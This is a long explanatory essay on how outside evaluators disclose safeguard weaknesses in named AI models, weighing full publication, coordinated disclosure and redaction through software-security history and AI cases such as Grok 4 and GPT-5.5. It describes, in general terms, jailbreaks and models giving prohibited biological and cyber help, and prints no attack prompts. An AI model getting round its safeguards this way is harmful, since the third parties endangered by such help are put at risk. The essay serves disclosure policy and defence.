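# Disclosing safety weaknesses that outside evaluators find in named AI models

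## What an outside finding about a model's safeguards contains

Developers of large AI models add safeguards, which include trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and anything else that stops a model from giving harmful help. A third-party evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model, whether hired, invited or acting on its own initiative. If an evaluator finds that a named model gives harmful help its safeguards should have stopped, the evaluator has found a safeguard weakness and has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. This decision is hardest for biology and cyber attacks, where a published detail can reach people able to exploit the weakness as soon as it reaches those able to repair it.

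Suppose an evaluator sends a model, M, 100 dangerous requests about biology, and M answers 40 of them. M's refusal rate, the share of test requests that it declines, is 60%. The evaluator also has the requests, M's replies, an opinion of how much harm the replies could do, and perhaps a jailbreak, which is a way of asking that gets past a model's safeguards. The table lists the parts of the finding, roughly from least to most useful to someone who wants to misuse the model.

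| Part | In the case of M | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some current model has weak biological safeguards | Very little |
| Severity | The replies would help a person with some training | A reason to go looking |
| Name | The model is M | A place to look |
| Failure rate | 40 of 100 | An idea of how many attempts to expect |
| Topic | The branch of biology concerned | A subject to ask about |
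| Method | The jailbreak, if the evaluator needed one | A way in, without the work of finding it |
| Prompts | The exact wording of the requests | Text to copy |
| Answers | M's 40 replies | The harmful information itself |

Which parts of a finding would most help a misuser varies. If the model answered plainly worded requests, there is no method to withhold, and a misuser who learns the model's name and the topic knows nearly everything needed to get the same answers. Once the developer repairs the model, the prompts lose most of their value, but the answers remain useful because they can be used without the model.

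The share of requests a model answers in a test is only an estimate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal industry department, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval, the range to expect on similar questions, is 74% to 89%. The same calculation for a model that answers 40 of 100 harmful requests gives about 31% to 50%, so a rival that answered 45 would not clearly have weaker safeguards. The 40% is also not the chance that a determined person will succeed, because that person can try again. If every attempt at a request had an independent 40% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one answer 92% of the time, but if the model always refuses the same 60 requests, repeating them gains nothing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore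 asks evaluators to report which safeguards were switched on and how much effort the test allowed the attacker.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

The usual vocabulary for these dangers comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom divides these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea from which a capable person can work out the rest, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. In these terms, M's harmful answers would be a data hazard, and the jailbreak would be an idea hazard even if it were described only in outline.

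An attention hazard arises when publicity points misusers to a possibility or a target, even if every fact involved is already public. Bostrom explains that an adversary faces a "vast search task" because there are countless ways of doing harm, and anything that marks out the potent ones shortens the search. It follows, he notes, that the more closely defenders focus their discussions on their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. Naming a weak model has the same effect. Anyone can try M, but a misuser with a dozen models to choose from has no particular reason to start with M until somebody publishes its refusal rate.

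Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, an evaluator who announces a grave weakness without naming the model may prompt others to try to identify it.

Bostrom's catalogue of the ways true information can do harm doesn't settle whether to publish, because he expressly left aside how common those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. His definition of an information hazard also covers only true information. If M's 40 answers are confident but false, they are not information hazards, although the news that M gives them could still lead people to use M.

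### How a weak safeguard differs from a dangerous capability and from a software bug

A refusal rate doesn't measure M's capability, so it can't show whether M's answers are nonsense. A dangerous capability is harmful work that a model can do without safeguards, and a safeguard weakness is a failure to prevent that work. To measure capability, some evaluators use versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI supplies such versions to certain outside testers, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). To measure safeguards, evaluators need the version that the public will use.

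*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported a safeguard weakness and a capability finding in the same issue. The safeguard weakness was in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests, and it drew out prohibited cyber content on every query tested. The capability finding came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on 285 hacking challenges and placed it about eight months behind the leading closed models. This finding does not show what DeepSeek's model would refuse.

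A software bug sits in code that somebody wrote, so a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, change them, and check that the attack no longer works. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes machine-learning models, so their vulnerabilities are often harder to identify precisely, yet can be easy to exploit. The weakness in M is a tendency rather than a faulty line of code. The evaluator measured it on a sample, and the developer may reduce it without removing it. Britain's AISI and National Cyber Security Centre still think the comparison with software is worth pursuing. They examined how far it holds in *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought that bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting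 weaknesses on terms set by the company, could help here much as vulnerability disclosure helps with ordinary software.

Biology and cyber differ in who can repair the harm. If M helps people break into computers, M's developer can strengthen its safeguards, but the makers and operators of the targeted software can also act, by patching holes and watching their networks. New Zealand's NCSC advised these network defenders in *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*. They are under strain. Melissa Hathaway, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), argued that AI models now find exploitable flaws at a speed and scale that upset the old balance between finding flaws and fixing them.

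Biology has no equivalent of a software patch to protect the target of an attack. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, notes that chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, has no licensed therapeutic, and that people have almost no immunity to the bird flu viruses that worry pandemic planners. Health agencies and vaccine makers can prepare only slowly. Only M's developer could make any quick repair, and if M is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the developer cannot recall the copies.

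### Biological misuse that a developer has reported

The same Anthropic report, from September 2026, is the fullest public account so far of people using a commercial model for worrying biology. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. In one, a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers used a competitor's more permissive model for the requests that Claude would refuse. This is direct evidence that some users already sort models by how much they refuse, and that behaviour makes a published refusal rate an attention hazard. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to have been mainly clerical, so the weak safeguard did limited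 damage.

A sweep of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists in its five cases intended harm, or present the cases as a sign of imminent attack. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before release, was more alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" drawing on AI. Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries and most of the scientific details because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. Outsiders therefore have little means of deciding between the two views.

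### Who the evaluators are and what they may say

Hired testers tend to have the most access to a model and the least freedom to discuss what they find. OpenAI gives its outside assessors early versions of models and, where the work calls for it, versions with fewer safeguards or access to the model's written reasoning. In exchange, they sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal specified information. OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it has released treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, though one exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version. So a tester who found the 40 answers before M's launch would need written permission to publish them, but might not need it after the launch. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular are among the groups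 that have published under this arrangement. OpenAI offers them payment, which it says never depends on the result.

Government institutes publish findings in their own names, though they may rely on the developer for access or test material. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI provided the malicious queries.

An evaluator's non-profit status doesn't show whether it was working under contract, since the same organisation can be under contract on one job and independent on the next. FAR.AI tests models before release for developers, including OpenAI, and after release for governments, including the EU's AI Office. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) with Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher who has reported jailbreaks independently. In their experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and decide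 for themselves when to fix the problems.

Academics and independent users who have signed nothing don't have to keep their findings secret for the developer. But they run a legal risk, because probing a model for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and companies' promises of protection for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Joining a bug bounty lowers that risk but can restrict what participants publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of Anthropic's programme for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, which bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent. OpenAI's equivalent puts all prompts, completions and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model lets anyone submit findings without signing anything, and publish them after agreeing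 the timing with the company.

Journalists are the furthest removed from the developer. In April 2026 The New York Times published an investigation into how leading models respond to requests about biological weapons, based on chat transcripts that scientists had shared. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that the newspaper named the products and described some of their answers.

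An evaluator who is free to speak can still be wrong. A paid tester has an incentive to please the client, and some unpaid researchers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge, publish to gain attention or to retaliate. ISED asks every evaluator to disclose its relationship with the developer so that readers can take these motives into account.

### Three courses and how they combine

An evaluator can choose full publication, which releases the finding with the model's name, the method and the evidence, without waiting for a fix. In coordinated disclosure, the evaluator notifies the developer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The interval is an embargo, an agreed period in which only the developer, and sometimes other affected parties, know of the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that embargoes in software traditionally lasted a few months. In redaction, the evaluator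 publishes the finding but removes selected details. The evaluator may then add restricted access, releasing those details only to recipients who have passed a check.

An evaluator can combine these options, because each part of a finding can go to a different audience at a different time. M's developer might receive everything today, and a government institute might learn the topic and severity next week. In three months, the evaluator might publish M's name and the 40% figure but never publish the prompts and answers.

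In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The team tested eight open-weight models on requests across eleven kinds of harm, first plainly worded and then with known jailbreaks applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The team gave the developers 14 days' notice, then published each model's name with an overall grade. It pooled the results for each kind of harm across all eight models. It withheld the prompts, the code and the identity of the attacks, and kept the full evidence for authorised reviewers. For weapons capable of mass casualties, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled figure.

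Maple and colleagues would not publish a figure such as "40 of 100" for a named model on a named kind of harm, whether the category was dangerous or mild. Danger was only part of the reason. Their automated judge made more errors than their target allowed, and they tested each kind of harm with only 24 base prompts. They had decided to publish results this sensitive only with a margin of error, and they could not yet calculate one that accounted for the judge's mistakes.

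## The case for publishing in full

Full publication would have given any reader everything that Maple and colleagues withheld, including the prompts and the attacks. The case for it comes mostly from software security, where researchers and software companies argued through the 1990s over who should be told about a flaw.

### The full-disclosure movement

In 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe security flaws and discuss remedies (Synack, *From subversives to CEOs*). In *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ* (1996), the list's moderator, Aleph One, asked members to describe flaws in detail, including how to exploit and fix them. Members could post exploits, working programs that use a flaw to break in.

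The security technologist Bruce Schneier became a prominent defender of full disclosure. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), he traced the movement to frustration with CERT, a clearing house for software flaws founded in 1988. CERT told the vendor privately and published only once a fix existed, so vendors had no reason to hurry and many flaws went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Schneier added that companies dismissed flaws as theoretical when researchers announced them without details, and fixed them only after researchers published everything. "Public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security," he wrote. His account is a participant's history and does not measure the effect of disclosure, but economists have since studied how vendors respond to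 it.

Schneier described the aim as shrinking the "window of exposure", the area under a graph of danger against time. Suppose a secret flaw poses one unit of danger a week, and publication raises that to five. If the vendor would take 50 weeks to fix it in private and two weeks under public pressure, secrecy leads to 50 units of danger and publication to 10. If public pressure shortens the repair only to 20 weeks, publication leads to 100 units, so secrecy is better. Schneier's case therefore depends on publication making repairs much faster.

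Marcus Ranum disagreed in an essay that appeared alongside Schneier's, calling disclosure a marketing ploy that had created a grey market in exploits, according to a notice on Bugtraq, *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007). Bugtraq declined as bug bounties spread, and closed in 2021. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reported that it returned in August 2026 with a new maintainer, Jonathan Brossard, who promised "full disclosure, researcher-first, no corporate filter".

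### What users and buyers can do with the news

Schneier argued that secrecy prevents people from judging their own risk. In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (2008), he added that companies build only as much security as their customers know to ask for, and that customers learn what to ask for when weaknesses are disclosed.

A software flaw mainly endangers the software's users, who can switch it off, but the weak biological safeguards of model M mainly endanger people other than its users. A customer who cancels a subscription to M is no safer from a pathogen that somebody else makes with M's help. Enough cancellations might persuade the developer to strengthen the safeguards, but some customers want a permissive model, as the life-science platform in Anthropic's report did.

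News of a weakness is more useful when the user is also the person at risk. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* advises parents not to let teenagers use Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, partly because of its weak safeguards and harmful content. A parent can follow that advice the same day. A business that builds a model into its own product can also respond. CyberScoop reported on tests by the security firm SplxAI in July 2025, in which Grok 4's safety and security results improved sharply once the testers added basic instructions. But these instructions affect only that business's product, and someone who wants to misuse the model can go to the original instead.

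A member of the public who learns of a serious weakness in biology can change products, complain, or press a legislator to act. A hospital that learns M is helping hackers can patch its computers sooner. They need to know which model is weak, how badly and in what field, but they don't need the prompts or M's 40 answers. Buyers can likewise compare models using the cost estimates in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) without reading any of the attacks. The team estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four named models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. The team found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

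### Whether checking a finding requires the prompts

Schneier argued for publishing full details because a company can deny anything vaguer. He gave the example of Niels Ferguson, a researcher who found a flaw in Intel's video encryption but withheld it for fear of prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and prospective buyers could only decide whom to trust. Schneier also held that demonstration code is the only way to verify that a patch works. The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, similarly do not count an issue as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*.

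A refusal rate is easier to check without the original material. A second evaluator could write 100 fresh requests in the same branch of biology and send them to the same version of M. M answered 40 of the original 100 requests. If the new ones were as demanding, chance alone would rarely take the count outside a range of about 26 to 54, so a count of 5 would cast serious doubt on the original finding. The second evaluator would need the model version, the date, the settings, the topic and the rule for grading answers. Fresh requests are also a better test of a repair, because a developer can block 100 known prompts without changing how M responds to new ones.

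Two kinds of claim can't be checked without the withheld material. If a jailbreak depends on exact wording, nobody can confirm it without the words. If the developer disputes how much M's answers would help someone misusing it, an expert has to read them. Even so, the evaluator could send the material to a few competent people rather than publish it. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, leaves out the successful prompts but offers them to researchers who want to replicate the work. Everyone else then has to trust those researchers, a real drawback that full publication avoids.

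Publishing the prompts doesn't guarantee that readers can check the result. The developer can change a hosted model at any time, so a model that refuses a prompt today may have answered it last week. An evaluator who expects a dispute needs dated records of what the model produced, whether or not those records are made public.

### Whose reputation secrecy protects

Software flaws hurt users much more than they hurt the company that sold the software. Schneier wrote in 2007 that a shrewd vendor therefore treats them "less as a software problem, and more as a PR problem". Publishing a flaw makes the PR problem worse, until fixing the flaw costs the vendor less than leaving it in place.

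This argument carries over to AI better than the argument about users does. If M helps somebody plan an attack, most of the harm falls on people other than M's developer and customers, so the developer has even less commercial reason to act than a software vendor. Developers can also use their contracts with hired testers and the terms of their bug bounties to control much of what the public hears.

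But a developer can be embarrassed even if the prompts stay private. A credible evaluator causes most of the embarrassment by naming M and reporting 40 answers out of 100. Even the threat of embarrassment may be enough to make the developer act. Adam Shostack, another security specialist, objected in Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure* that it is the threat of full disclosure that forces vendors to fix problems. Schneier nearly agreed in the 2007 essay, calling the threat almost as good as publication, provided that researchers remain willing to carry it out.

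Evaluators also have reputations to build. Schneier conceded in 2001 that publishing a flaw is "a play for publicity", often by someone selling security products or services. He pointed out that a selfish motive doesn't make the information false. But it does give the evaluator a reason to exaggerate the finding, and readers a reason to want it checked.

### What misusers already know

Keeping a weakness secret achieves little if attackers have already found it. Schneier thought they usually had, because they do their own research and sometimes know of a flaw for months before the vendor does.

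Recent experience with Linux supports part of this. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, said in March 2026 that the project's private security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Many were duplicates, because researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code. In May the project told reporters to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several people often find the same bug on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret".

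A safeguard weakness can be easier still to find. If M answers plain requests, a misuser needs only an account to discover this. However, the Linux maintainers were counting researchers who reported bugs, and no comparable count exists of would-be poisoners who have tried M. A determined misuser may well have found the weakness, but somebody less determined or less skilled may not have. That matters because, as Schneier himself wrote, the danger from a flaw rises by orders of magnitude once somebody writes a tool that lets people exploit it without understanding it, and a jailbreak that works when pasted into a chat window is that kind of tool.

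The Linux maintainers want bugs found with AI discussed in public, but they tell people who report them not to post the reproducer, the material that triggers the bug, and to supply it privately if a maintainer asks. *ADVERSA*, which reports jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, took a similar approach. It was published without advance notice to the companies because the general techniques were already in the literature, but it withheld the exact wording because that could help attackers. Wide knowledge of a weakness is a good reason to skip the embargo but a much weaker reason to publish the prompts.

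### Grok 4 in July 2025

Grok 4 is a useful case because an outsider published first and then recorded what the developer did. xAI released the model without the safety report that leading developers usually provide. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) found that the company would not answer questions about whether one existed. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not public. An anonymous tester supplied some of the missing information on the forum LessWrong, concluding that the model appeared to have "no meaningful safety guardrails" (Futurism, *Ring The Alarm*).

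| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| 10 and 11 July | The tester examines the model |
| By 15 July | The tester publishes the findings under the model's name |
| 15 July | The tester reports that xAI has added simple keyword filters for some topics, and that these stop none of the methods used in the tests |
| 16 July | The tester reports a brief conversation with a member of xAI's safety staff, and no further safeguards |
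| 20 August | xAI last updates its model card, which describes filters and very low rates of harmful answers |

The timing and subject of the first filters suggest that the post prompted them. They covered biological and chemical requests and self-harm, all of which the tester had examined. But xAI was under other pressure that week. An earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler, and the company had apologised. On 15 July Willison (2025) quoted an xAI statement that it had changed Grok 4's instructions to fix two other embarrassing behaviours, including looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Researchers at rival companies were criticising the lack of a safety report. These complaints better explain a general hurry to make fixes than a filter on biology. The tester also understood that xAI had always meant to filter such requests and that the filters worked poorly, so the company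 may have been finishing work it had already planned.

The link to the August document is weaker. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, and at most about 1% when the company added jailbreaks. It also describes filters that use a model to recognise requests about biological and chemical weapons, a more capable method than matching keywords. xAI doesn't mention the tester or give a figure for the same requests before the changes. It also doesn't report rerunning the July tests, so its low rates don't establish that those failures had stopped.

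One case also cannot show what would have happened if the tester had written to xAI privately and waited. It does show that a developer can change a hosted model's safeguards within a week of release. It also shows an advantage of publishing follow-up reports. Without the tester's update, a reader who heard that xAI had added filters might have assumed that the filters worked. Any lasting effect on the company is hard to see. A year later, FAR.AI ranked Grok 4.5 among the two weaker models of the four it tested, but FAR.AI used determined attacks, whereas the July tester had said that no jailbreak was needed.

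### Whether publication arms misusers

Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, compared publishing flaws to shouting "Fire" in a crowded theatre. Schneier replied that "there actually is a fire". In 2008 he also praised a Dutch court for refusing to blame researchers for the damage to NXP, a chip maker that had sold a defective chip. By Schneier's reasoning, the tester of Grok 4 gave misusers only what they could have got by asking the model themselves. Scientists who worked on H5N1 bird flu also pointed to what was already public when they defended publishing their methods.

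The reply is convincing while anyone can use the model and get the answers with a plain request. It doesn't cover the attention hazard of naming the model, or the period after a repair, when M no longer gives the 40 answers but anyone can read them in print. If the evaluator needed a jailbreak, only people who knew how to jailbreak M could get the answers from it.

In 2001, Schneier set his own limits on publishing. He wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and he approved of demonstration code but thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. A researcher can prove that a software flaw exists without building a tool for beginners, but the text that proves a jailbreak works is usually also the text a beginner would paste in. Schneier also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody could easily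 fix them and exploiting them would cause serious harm. A biological weakness in an open-weight model fits that description closely. Nobody can recall the copies, so publication would raise the danger without shortening the time they remain exposed.

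## The case for telling the developer first, with a deadline

The few weeks' notice that Schneier favoured resembles coordinated disclosure, which is now normal practice in software security. Researchers tell the vendor first because nobody else can repair the product, and they set a deadline because vendors without one often delay indefinitely.

### From report to publication

Much of the written guidance comes from CERT/CC, the clearing house that Schneier criticised in 2001 for publishing only after a fix existed. CERT/CC divides the disclosure process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

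Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a web server that lets strangers read private files. The researcher sends the vendor a description and a planned publication date, and the vendor acknowledges the report. An analyst at the vendor then tries to reproduce the flaw. Some reports fail at this point because, as CERT/CC's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure* warns, they describe the problem too vaguely to reproduce. If the flaw is real, the vendor judges its severity and prioritizes the fix. Engineers write and test a patch, the vendor releases it, and the public learns of the flaw and the patch together. Users remain exposed until they install the patch.

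The evaluator and the developer may disagree about whether the flaw is real or serious. When CERT/CC handles a case, it invites the vendor to make a statement and publishes that statement even if it contradicts CERT/CC's own assessment. An evaluator could do the same with model M, printing the developer's objections beside the finding that M answered 40 of 100 dangerous requests.

### Deadlines and exceptions

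Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC now publishes flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It considers that deadline already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects indefinite secrecy, because researchers who see no responsible route to publication often release flaws themselves to pressure the vendor into fixing them. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

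Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, adopted deadlines after its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came, according to the team's FAQ (Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, when the FAQ was last updated, the team had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under a 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time.

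The 95.5% figure somewhat overstates how often vendors met the 90-day limit, because from February 2015 the team could allow 14 extra days when a fix was nearly ready. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities in that period, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days, or about 85%, and another 238 in the extra 14 days. An unknown researcher also couldn't expect the same response. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports that carry no deadline. It also describes the years before deadlines from memory, without figures to compare with the 95.5%.

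In November 2026 Project Zero adopted a simpler *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, under which it publishes 90 days after the report, regardless of when the vendor fixes the flaw. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team also dropped the 14-day extension and a 30-day delay that gave users time to install a patch. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explained that attackers with AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the delay created "a false sense of secrecy". AI has also made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo.

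Project Zero is shortening the period in steps because vendors objected to a sudden change. They warned that it would expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs, and that engineers might neglect worse flaws that had no deadline. Some vendors might also stop trying to meet a deadline they thought they couldn't meet.

If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days instead. Project Zero will publish at once if somebody else has already released the details, or earlier than planned if the vendor asks. It will wait longer only if publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay could help prevent, and it has done so five times in 12 years. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

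Software specialists disagree about whether a more dangerous flaw calls for a shorter or a longer embargo. Silvanovich ignores severity when setting the date, because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Under CERT/CC's policy, especially serious threats will probably lead to earlier publication, yet its *Disclosure Timing* lists severe impact, particularly on safety-critical systems, among the reasons to hold back. Both positions are reasonable, because a more harmful flaw makes each week without a repair more dangerous and also makes it more dangerous to publish before the repair is ready. A biological weakness in M would increase both dangers.

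### Announcing a report without its details

In July 2025 Project Zero began to announce reports long before it published them. Within about a week of telling a vendor about a flaw, it names the vendor and product and gives the report date and deadline. One of the first entries in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists a Windows report sent to Microsoft on 17 July, with a deadline of 15 October. The team has kept the practice under its new policy.

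Willis (2025), who announced the change for Project Zero, wanted to help companies that build on other companies' products. A chip maker may fix a driver months before phone makers include the fix in their own updates, and phone owners stay exposed in the meantime. Willis called the early notice "an alert, not a blueprint". It lets the phone maker know that there is something to ask about.

CERT/CC advises "Don't tease" because, in its experience, a skilled person who hears only that some feature of a product has a vulnerability can often find it. This conflicts with Project Zero's position less than it seems to, because CERT/CC is worried about rumours that point to a feature, whereas Project Zero names only the product. Windows, for example, is so large that news of one more flaw in it hardly narrows an attacker's search.

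An evaluator could publish a similar notice about M: "We reported a safeguard weakness in M on 1 March and will publish on 30 May." Businesses that build on M would know to question its developer. But weaknesses are much easier to look for in M than in Windows, since anyone can type requests into M. If the weakness is that M answers plainly worded questions it should refuse, adding the word "biology" to the notice would tell readers nearly everything they need to find it. The notice would reveal less if the weakness were a jailbreak that took weeks to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, so readers would learn little from hearing that M has one.

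### When several vendors share a flaw

Some flaws affect many products at once, usually because vendors have used the same component or followed the same standard. Each vendor then needs to know, and none should publish while the others are exposed. If all *N* participants talk to each other, they need *N*(*N* − 1)/2 lines of communication, or 45 for ten participants. CERT/CC has therefore usually acted as a hub, which reduces the 45 lines to nine if it is one of the ten.

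As coordinator, CERT/CC contacts the vendors, helps them develop and test patches, and negotiates the publication date. If a vendor doesn't reply, the coordinator tries to warn those further down the supply chain, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. But CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* says a coordinator is almost certain either to miss an affected vendor or to keep some vendors waiting for the rest.

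Secrecy also becomes harder to keep as more participants are told. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking, a case with ten participants would leak 18% of the time, and one with 30 would leak 45% of the time. CERT/CC therefore suggests shorter embargoes for larger cases. It will still inform anyone it trusts who can help with a solution, including vendors whose products are safe and operators of critical infrastructure at risk. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with anyone except the vendor responsible for the fix. It has seen wider embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about who is told.

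A jailbreak can affect several developers even though they share no code. *Policy Pulse* classifies universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Suppose the jailbreak that works on M also works on a rival, N. If the evaluator tells only M's developer and publishes the method once M is repaired, people who want to misuse N get a working jailbreak, and N's developer has had no warning. So the evaluator needs to test other models before agreeing to a date, and needs permission to tell their developers.

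In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it as a step towards the dedicated clearinghouse they propose, but the tool works only if developers choose to respond.

### Which steps carry over to AI safeguards

In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) considered how much of this procedure would suit AI safeguards. Professional Security reported that they started with the NCSC's toolkit for software disclosure and drew on AISI's experience judging a competition to attack AI agents. Their recommendations mostly concern the first half of the process. Developers should define which findings they want, and should look for weaknesses and deal with them before inviting outsiders. Reports should be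 easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

They also warned that sorting and managing the reports could be expensive, and that running a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they left several questions for further research, including how to repair the weaknesses, how to handle attacks that work on several models, how open the programmes should be, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used. The same answer about computer intrusion might do little harm in a classroom tool but a lot in an agent that can run commands.

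Reporting and reproduction carry over well. The developer of M can rerun the 100 requests on the same version and check whether the count is near 40. An identifier for each conversation would let the developer look up the original exchange, which helps when a model gives different answers to the same request on different days.

It is harder to say when M has been fixed. If the developer's changes reduce the number of dangerous answers from 40 to five, the developer may consider M fixed while the evaluator objects that five is too many. Project Zero had similar arguments about software, sometimes exchanging several messages over a single flaw, which is partly why Silvanovich's team stopped tying publication to a fix. A firm publication date suits M for the same reason. The evaluator can publish both counts on the agreed day, even if the two sides still disagree about whether M has been fixed.

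A fix is much easier to deploy to a hosted model than to ordinary software. Every user gets the new version at once, so there is no reason to delay public disclosure further while users install it, and attackers have no patch to reverse-engineer. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but cannot fix the copies already downloaded.

The seven-day rule for flaws under attack is difficult to apply to hosted AI models. When criminals exploit a software flaw, the victims and the security firms that investigate can often see the traces. But conversations with a hosted model are visible mainly to its developer, so an evaluator who has found a weakness can't tell whether others are using it unless the developer says so.

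Publication at the deadline needs the most adjustment. Project Zero defends releasing details of unrepaired flaws by arguing that a real attack usually requires a chain of several flaws, and that an attacker skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could have managed without the report. But a jailbreak is often enough by itself. If the evaluator of M followed Project Zero's rule exactly, people with no skill could get a working jailbreak for an unrepaired model on day 90.

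An evaluator can keep the deadline but publish less detail when it arrives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still let contracts keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but would allow researchers to describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or a reasonable period has passed. The developer would still have a reason to hurry, because the evaluator could publish the model's name and failure rate at the deadline.

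### Who accepts reports about AI models

Telling the developer first assumes that the developer will accept the report. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the ways someone who had found a jailbreak could report it. Among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reports, and the terms varied widely. In the table, "mass-casualty weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

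| Developer and subject | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mass-casualty weapons | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, mass-casualty weapons | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | No disclosure without express consent, even after a fix |
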